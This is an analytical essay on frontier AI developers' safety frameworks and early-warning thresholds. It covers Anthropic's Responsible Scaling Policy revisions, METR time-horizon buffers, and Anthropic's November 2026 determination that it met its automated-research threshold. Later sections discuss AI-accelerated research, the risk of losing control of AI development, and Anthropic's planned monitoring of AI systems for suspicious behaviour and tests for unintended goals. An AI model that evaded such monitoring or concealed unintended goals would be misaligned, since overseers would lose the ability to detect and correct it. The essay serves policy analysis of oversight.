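Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. It had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people thought the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and that people would not react the same way to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they might now weaken theirs too.

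Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives his personal reply in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that in the first version it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate the danger.

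This clause weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. In version 3.0 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic removed the commitment in advance, when it could have kept it and used the escape clause if needed.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They also note that the company did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic may still pause by choice, and since April 2026 its policy has included a statement that it would strongly consider doing so in situations that its formal commitments don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that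 on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A discretionary pause can reduce risk as much as a promised one, but other people can't plan around it.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Beside each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For new biological weapons, it plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength. It recommends that developers have a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Meeting this recommendation would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND for resisting theft by governments. Anthropic thinks the additional measures in the recommendation are necessary but won't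 promise to take them alone.

Anthropic does promise more in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model past its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If there are competitors at that level and all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can. Neither promise applies to a close race in which only some companies have strong safeguards, which is when a promise to delay would be most useful.

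OpenAI may also adjust its own safeguard requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The forecaster in Norman warns a suburb about a tornado regardless of what other forecasters do, partly because residents, not the forecaster, have to act on the warning, and the weather service doesn't lose customers to a rival. An AI company, by contrast, has to pay for the response to its own alert.

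Competition gives a company a reason to make its response to a crossed threshold conditional on what others do, but much less reason to make the announcement conditional. A company can declare that a model has crossed a threshold even if it won't act alone. Anthropic has promised something close to this, committing to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed the thresholds and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models add to the same danger. Such an announcement protects people less than a tornado warning that sends them to shelter, but it gives governments information they can act on.

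### Risk tiers under the EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They also agree to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. Issuing a watch would require this kind of forecast, but a forecast alone doesn't oblige anyone to prepare.

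OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company also uses to comply with Californian law, has three tiers for most dangers. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 have almost the same wording as High and Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from that framework in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, so Tier 1 restores a bottom level. The company has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

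The two OpenAI documents also address different scales of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second document's response is also more general. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also published a separate framework for its legal obligations. People may therefore have to read two documents from the same company to find out what a level triggers.

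### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the review that criticized rules for halting only after a model becomes critically dangerous, scored twelve companies' policies. The reviewers used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%.

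The reviewers found the same three gaps at almost every company: no number for the risk it would accept, no specified capability at which it would pause development, and no systematic search for unknown risks. Under the cost-loss rule, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or too low without a stated limit on risk.

The scores describe written policies, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They also rest on a demanding comparison with older industries, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. The 52% figure is more useful than the ranking. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but even the best combination of existing policies lacked nearly half of what the reviewers looked for. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which would probably gain marks for its Risk Reports and lose some for dropping the commitment to pause.

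## Evaluations meant to warn before a threshold is reached

Developers test their models only at intervals, and new safeguards can take months to build. Some companies have therefore used early-warning evaluations, which a model should pass while it is still some way short of the capability threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned early-warning evaluations for its critical capability levels. A model that passed one might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to run a new round after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model after the main run) and whenever effective compute had grown sixfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms.

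In February 2025, Google DeepMind named the pass mark the "alert threshold" and replaced the fixed intervals with a promise to test regularly. It said it might test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress became too fast for the buffer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts in spring 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached its first critical level for help with cyberattacks, but that a later version might reach it within months. The company began testing for the ability more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The alert amounted to a watch, because the company had defined it in advance, the danger was still uncertain, and the response was to prepare. But the framework set out no actions for anyone outside the company, so customers and governments could only read about the alert in the model's documentation.

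### Yellow and red lines

Anthropic used red and yellow lines for a similar purpose in its early testing. A red line was an ability that would make its existing protections inadequate, and a yellow line was a test result that a model should reach well before then. In principle, the yellow line added a stage between routine monitoring and the ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic had also promised to act as if a model had a red-line ability whenever it could not show that the model lacked it. Crossing the yellow line could therefore lead directly to the full response.

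Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety, published a framework with the same two colours in July 2025. Its yellow lines are early-warning indicators and its red lines are limits that a model must not cross. Together they create three zones:

- Green: the developer releases the model normally and keeps monitoring it.
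- Yellow: the developer strengthens its safeguards and releases the model only under controls.
- Red: the developer suspends development, release or both.

The laboratory tested a range of recent models against these lines in a companion report. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry.

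The yellow zone requires more than a watch does, because the developer has to restrict the model as well as prepare. It is also less useful when most models are in it, just as a tornado watch covering most of the United States all year would not help anyone decide when to prepare.

### Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint

Anthropic introduced something closer to a watch level in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version had required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. The second replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

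If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more thoroughly and speed up its preparation of stronger protections, but the model would not automatically need new safeguards. Like the alert threshold for meningitis, the checkpoint had its own trigger and a lighter response. The trigger was fairly concrete, since timing an expert on a software task is much easier than deciding whether help with a weapon is "significant".

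Anthropic's current policy does not include the checkpoint among its four thresholds. In its discussion of automated research, Anthropic says only that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards. Adding such a threshold would reintroduce a checkpoint, with some protections attached.

### What happened to the sixfold buffer

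Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and would design the tests to give a signal while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of triggering the signal in one round, its effective compute could be four times as high by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 (6/4) before the threshold. That margin had to cover errors in the tests and any time the company needed to respond.

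The October 2024 revision dropped the figure. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. Its staff would instead make informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next full round of tests. The company also lengthened the maximum interval for improvements made after the main training run from three months to six.

Anthropic had good reason to doubt the factor of six. A sixfold rise in effective compute might greatly improve a model's programming but barely change its knowledge of virology, so the same factor could be too small for one danger and larger than necessary for another. However, outsiders could check whether the company had kept to a factor of six, and they can't easily check an informal forecast.

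Reviewers outside the companies still want explicit margins. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to leave a margin of safety for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. To set a margin, a developer could start with the time it needs, which it can estimate better than how compute relates to danger. It could then convert that time into a test score, using a capability measure with a known growth rate.

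### What a time horizon measures

The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed tracking progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest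 form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Suppose h is five hours and b is 1. The model has an 80% chance of completing a 75-minute task, a 20% chance for a 20-hour task and a 10% chance for a 45-hour task. A company that wants reliable help would care about the 80% figure. Someone assessing misuse should look at the 20% and 10% figures, because an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success.

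A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in five hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and its tasks are tidier than most real work.

### How large the buffer would have to be

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to build stronger safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert level in one round and crosses it soon after, but the developer does not detect this until the next round, three months later. The safeguards take another six months, so the buffer between the alert level and the threshold must cover nine months of progress.

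If time horizons double every D months, nine months of progress multiplies them by 2<sup>9/D</sup>. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months, which gives a factor of 2<sup>9/7</sup>, or about 2.4. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives a factor of 2<sup>9/3.6</sup>, or about 5.7.

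The table shows the same calculation for faster and slower safeguards. The last column is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Time to build safeguards | Progress to cover | Buffer at 7-month doubling | Buffer at 3.6-month doubling | Alert level for a 40-hour threshold, at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
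| 3 months | 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.6 hours |
| 6 months | 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 hours |
| 12 months | 15 months | 4.4 | 18.0 | 2.2 hours |

If safeguards take six months to prepare, a developer that set its alert at 16 hours in March 2025 would now have to lower it to about seven hours. If it kept the alert at 16 hours, the model could pass the 40-hour mark more than four months before the safeguards were ready.

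The developer could also shrink the buffer it needs. Monthly tests would reduce the factor from 5.7 to about 3.8, and preparation that halved the time needed for safeguards would reduce it to 3.2. This is another argument for a watch, because early work lets the developer set the final alert closer to the threshold, which reduces false alarms.

These figures assume, among other things, that testing takes no time and that progress is smooth. A time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR. Two extra weeks would raise the factor from 5.7 to about 6.2. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best measured horizon jumped from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If those estimates were right, the increase from one model to the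 next was as large as the entire 2.4-fold buffer.

The calculation also treats each doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that this is not always true. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer with a threshold at 30 minutes and an alert at five minutes would have had almost no real buffer. Current models are far beyond that range, but a test of some other ability could have a similar range that nobody has found yet.

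The largest assumption is that a time horizon can stand in for a dangerous capability. METR's tasks mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. No developer has shown that a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon at a particular horizon. The factor of 5.7 therefore illustrates how fast progress uses up a buffer. To set an alert this way, a developer would need a growth rate for the dangerous ability itself.

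### Errors larger than the buffer

Even on software tasks, the measurements are imprecise. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about 11 times the lower bound, so the uncertainty about one model is wider than the 5.7-fold buffer.

A cautious developer could issue the alert when the upper end of the interval reached the alert level, rather than when the central estimate did. In the example with a 40-hour threshold, the alert level was about seven hours. If the new model's interval had the same proportions as Opus 4.5's, the developer would issue the alert at a central estimate of about 1 hour 40 minutes. This would make a missed event less likely but produce many more false alarms.

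Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

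A 10% error in the doubling time would put the buffer between 4.8 and 6.9, which a developer could tolerate. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon is equivalent to more than four months of progress at the latest rate. This error would matter less if the developer defined both the alert and the threshold on METR's scale, because it would affect both. It would matter a great deal if the developer had concluded from real attacks that 40 hours of human work was dangerous.

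### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. It had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were estimated instead of measured. Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

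Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

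The seven-month doubling time was an average over models released since 2019, and Cotra writes that even at the start of 2026 it was unclear whether the recent trend was faster than the long-run one. Part of the fall from 7 to 3.6 months may therefore have happened before March 2025. Only the recent rate matters for setting a buffer today.

Measurement is getting harder for two main reasons. The first is cost. If METR wanted two people to attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, it would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, and by the time they finished, the models might have moved beyond those tasks too. The second is that a computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good, and they disagree. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

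Evaluators therefore rely more on scattered evidence. In September 2026 METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026), a summary published that November, based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. An early-warning system is weaker when it depends on a developer's account of its own model than when it uses a measurement anyone can repeat.

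Some critics doubt that the benchmark represents real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

The comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work. How much this matters for an alert depends on the danger. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to handle materials and laboratory problems that a software test leaves out, so a benchmark could set off the alert much too early. Hacking is closer to METR's tasks, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attack has worked, so for hacking the benchmark's fast growth matters more than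 the slower growth in office work.

### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

In 2025, two companies had to decide what to do when their tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a biological threshold. The first was Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The trial was small and tested only written plans, not the ability to carry them out, but the difference was too large to dismiss.

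On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections in force. It had concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not determined that it had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. Anthropic described the added protections as precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the lower standard.

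OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate software for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, continuously monitored conversations for these, and set up procedures for acting against users who made them.

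Both decisions were warnings issued on watch-level evidence, because the companies applied the full set of safeguards while the danger was still uncertain. The cost-loss rule supports both decisions, because a missed biological threshold could contribute to an enormous loss, while an unnecessary filter mainly inconveniences some biologists and costs the company money.

Anthropic and OpenAI had issued the actual watches earlier, in February 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, it wrote that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and that it was already preparing them. The next day, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected the models to cross the threshold soon and was investing more in safeguards.

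The two notices gave lead times of 87 and 142 days. A company that needed six months for its safeguards and started only when it published the notice would have missed both dates. Anthropic had begun months before, so it could put ASL-3 into effect when Opus 4 came out. But neither company gave its notice a name or a numerical trigger, and both placed it in the documents for a new product, where a health agency that might also have wanted to prepare could easily have overlooked it.

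## Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it might soon meet the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight days later, in another version of the prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had again placed an alert where few people outside the industry would look for it.

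The threshold concerns AI systems that speed up the development of better AI systems. Each model could help build the next one sooner, which would leave people less time to test models and prepare safeguards. Anthropic's staff might also lose track of how their own models are made. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses its AI model, Claude, to accelerate its work.

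### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly because of AI.

The policy's example of a doubling, which Zinner quotes, is two years of progress at the baseline pace made in one year. If models normally gained 10 points a year on some scale, a doubling would mean gaining 20. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

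Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such a contribution. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace only by hiring more people or buying more computers would not meet the threshold. It must also seem likely that the trend would produce even greater acceleration if it continued.

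Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can act on a forecast, as the National Hurricane Center does when it warns a coast before the wind arrives. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, when the models may already be helping with the next round.

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, calls this an early-warning threshold. Meeting it means that research has become much faster or soon will, but doesn't mean that a catastrophe is near. An announcement that the threshold has been met could therefore be a warning about the pace of research but only a watch for the harm that might follow.

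Anthropic revised the threshold during 2026. In its February risk report, it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating it completely. The next risk report, in August, lists an updated threshold among Anthropic's policy changes, and the current version covers such acceleration.

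### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy to show further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software.

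The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

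METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, a year of work produces about 11 days less than two years of baseline progress, and no available measurement is precise enough to detect that difference. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but readers could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private evidence was already strong enough for a watch, although the public report described monitoring.

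### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. In it, the company cautioned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". This statement disclosed a weakness in the measurements to investors but did not raise the alert level.

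The first amendment followed on 2 November. Anthropic now wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, so the weakness it had described a week earlier was not hypothetical. At this point it still said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company gave the news site TechCrunch the same account. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.)

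The amendment also contained Anthropic's third-quarter results. The trade-press article *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the loss in its headline and listed the "new AI safety text" last in its summary, after revenue and computing commitments. That emphasis was reasonable for readers interested in the share sale, but it shows how easily people can miss a safety alert in a financial document.

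### METR's evidence

Three days later METR published two reviews. It had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its AI for free.

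The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
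| Index scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters more, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny suggests that the figure for all developers is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

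Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, someone could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Any outside agency that relied on released models would therefore see the acceleration late.

METR's overall judgement also concerned well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended research. Most of the team agreed with the estimate of roughly double speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

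Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

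That danger is real, since an alert about accelerating research could itself accelerate research, whereas publishing a radar image doesn't strengthen a storm. But the redactions left the public dependent on METR's judgement, and the process had other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

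### Had the threshold already been crossed?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from the published version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She judged that capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

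Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If each normally contributed half, and training runs kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Her estimate is about two to three times.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work if computing power stays fixed, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range of two to three times the rate therefore requires four to nine times as much work. She raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

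Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement doesn't confirm much. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. The tenfold estimate also assumes that AI has doubled the overall pace, so it can't show that the doubling happened.

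Cotra's reading of the threshold is reasonable, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the pace of model improvement has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, and the actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. Anthropic would have doubled its historical pace, but not the pace it would have reached without AI. To double the pace without AI, with AI's share still at 80%, it would have to improve its models at about 2.7 times the historical pace.

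The historical baseline is uncertain too. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and part of that period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If Anthropic had a faster extended period without such help, the recent acceleration would look smaller.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. But it was more than enough to justify a watch, because several estimates were close to two and some plausible ones were well above it.

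### The determination of 10 November

In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The next day, Anthropic filed its second amendment. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

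The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would have gotten a very different impression. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The table treats a doubling in the pace of research as the event, and shows which level each statement would correspond to.

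| Date | Statement | Main audience | Equivalent level | New duty for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 | Readers of the risk report | Monitoring | None |
| 26 October | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards | Investors | Monitoring | None |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | Investors and reporters | Watch | None stated |
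| 5 November | METR finds roughly double speed, and a plausible crossing by July | Readers of METR's website | Evidence for at least a watch | None |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but this is uncertain | Users of the model | Watch | None |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, on the basis of expectations | Investors | Warning | Anthropic's own planned measures |

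Anthropic's statement of 10 November resembles a hurricane warning, because the company issued it on a forecast it considered strong enough to act on. For the larger danger, that people lose control of AI development, the statement is at most a watch. In that case, the statement of 2 November looks more like a mesoscale discussion, in which forecasters tell other professionals that they may soon issue a watch.

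Anthropic's filing lacked much of the detail that makes a weather alert useful. A tornado watch specifies the counties and hours it covers, but the filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them. A government would have learned that the danger had increased, but not how long it had to prepare.

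Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude might be close to fully automating the research by the end of 2027. Both projections assume that recent trends will continue, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

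A prospectus also has to tell potential shareholders what could reduce the value of their investment, so a company has good reason to include many risks, even remote ones. Anthropic's prospectus also promoted the activity it warned about. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company presented AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and argued that it would lose to rivals without it. None of this makes the determination false, but a safety agency deciding what to do next needs different information from an investor deciding whether to buy shares.

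### The planned response

The policy attaches measures to the threshold. Zinner describes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems and employees. This is a sensible response if the company is worried about losing track of its own research.

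Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models have goals it did not intend. Some tests would examine a model's internal workings, and others would try to provoke it into misbehaving. The company wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. It intends to describe its progress in its risk reports, which outsiders review.

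Most of these measures are continuing projects, so a reader can't tell exactly what had to change on 11 November. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. By contrast, a district that crosses the meningitis epidemic threshold has four weeks to organize a vaccination campaign.

The policy's promise to delay development would be a more definite response, but it depends on competitors' models and safeguards. The determination alone therefore did not require Anthropic to stop anything, nor did it require governments or other companies to act.

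### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, but would continue smaller-scale research. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

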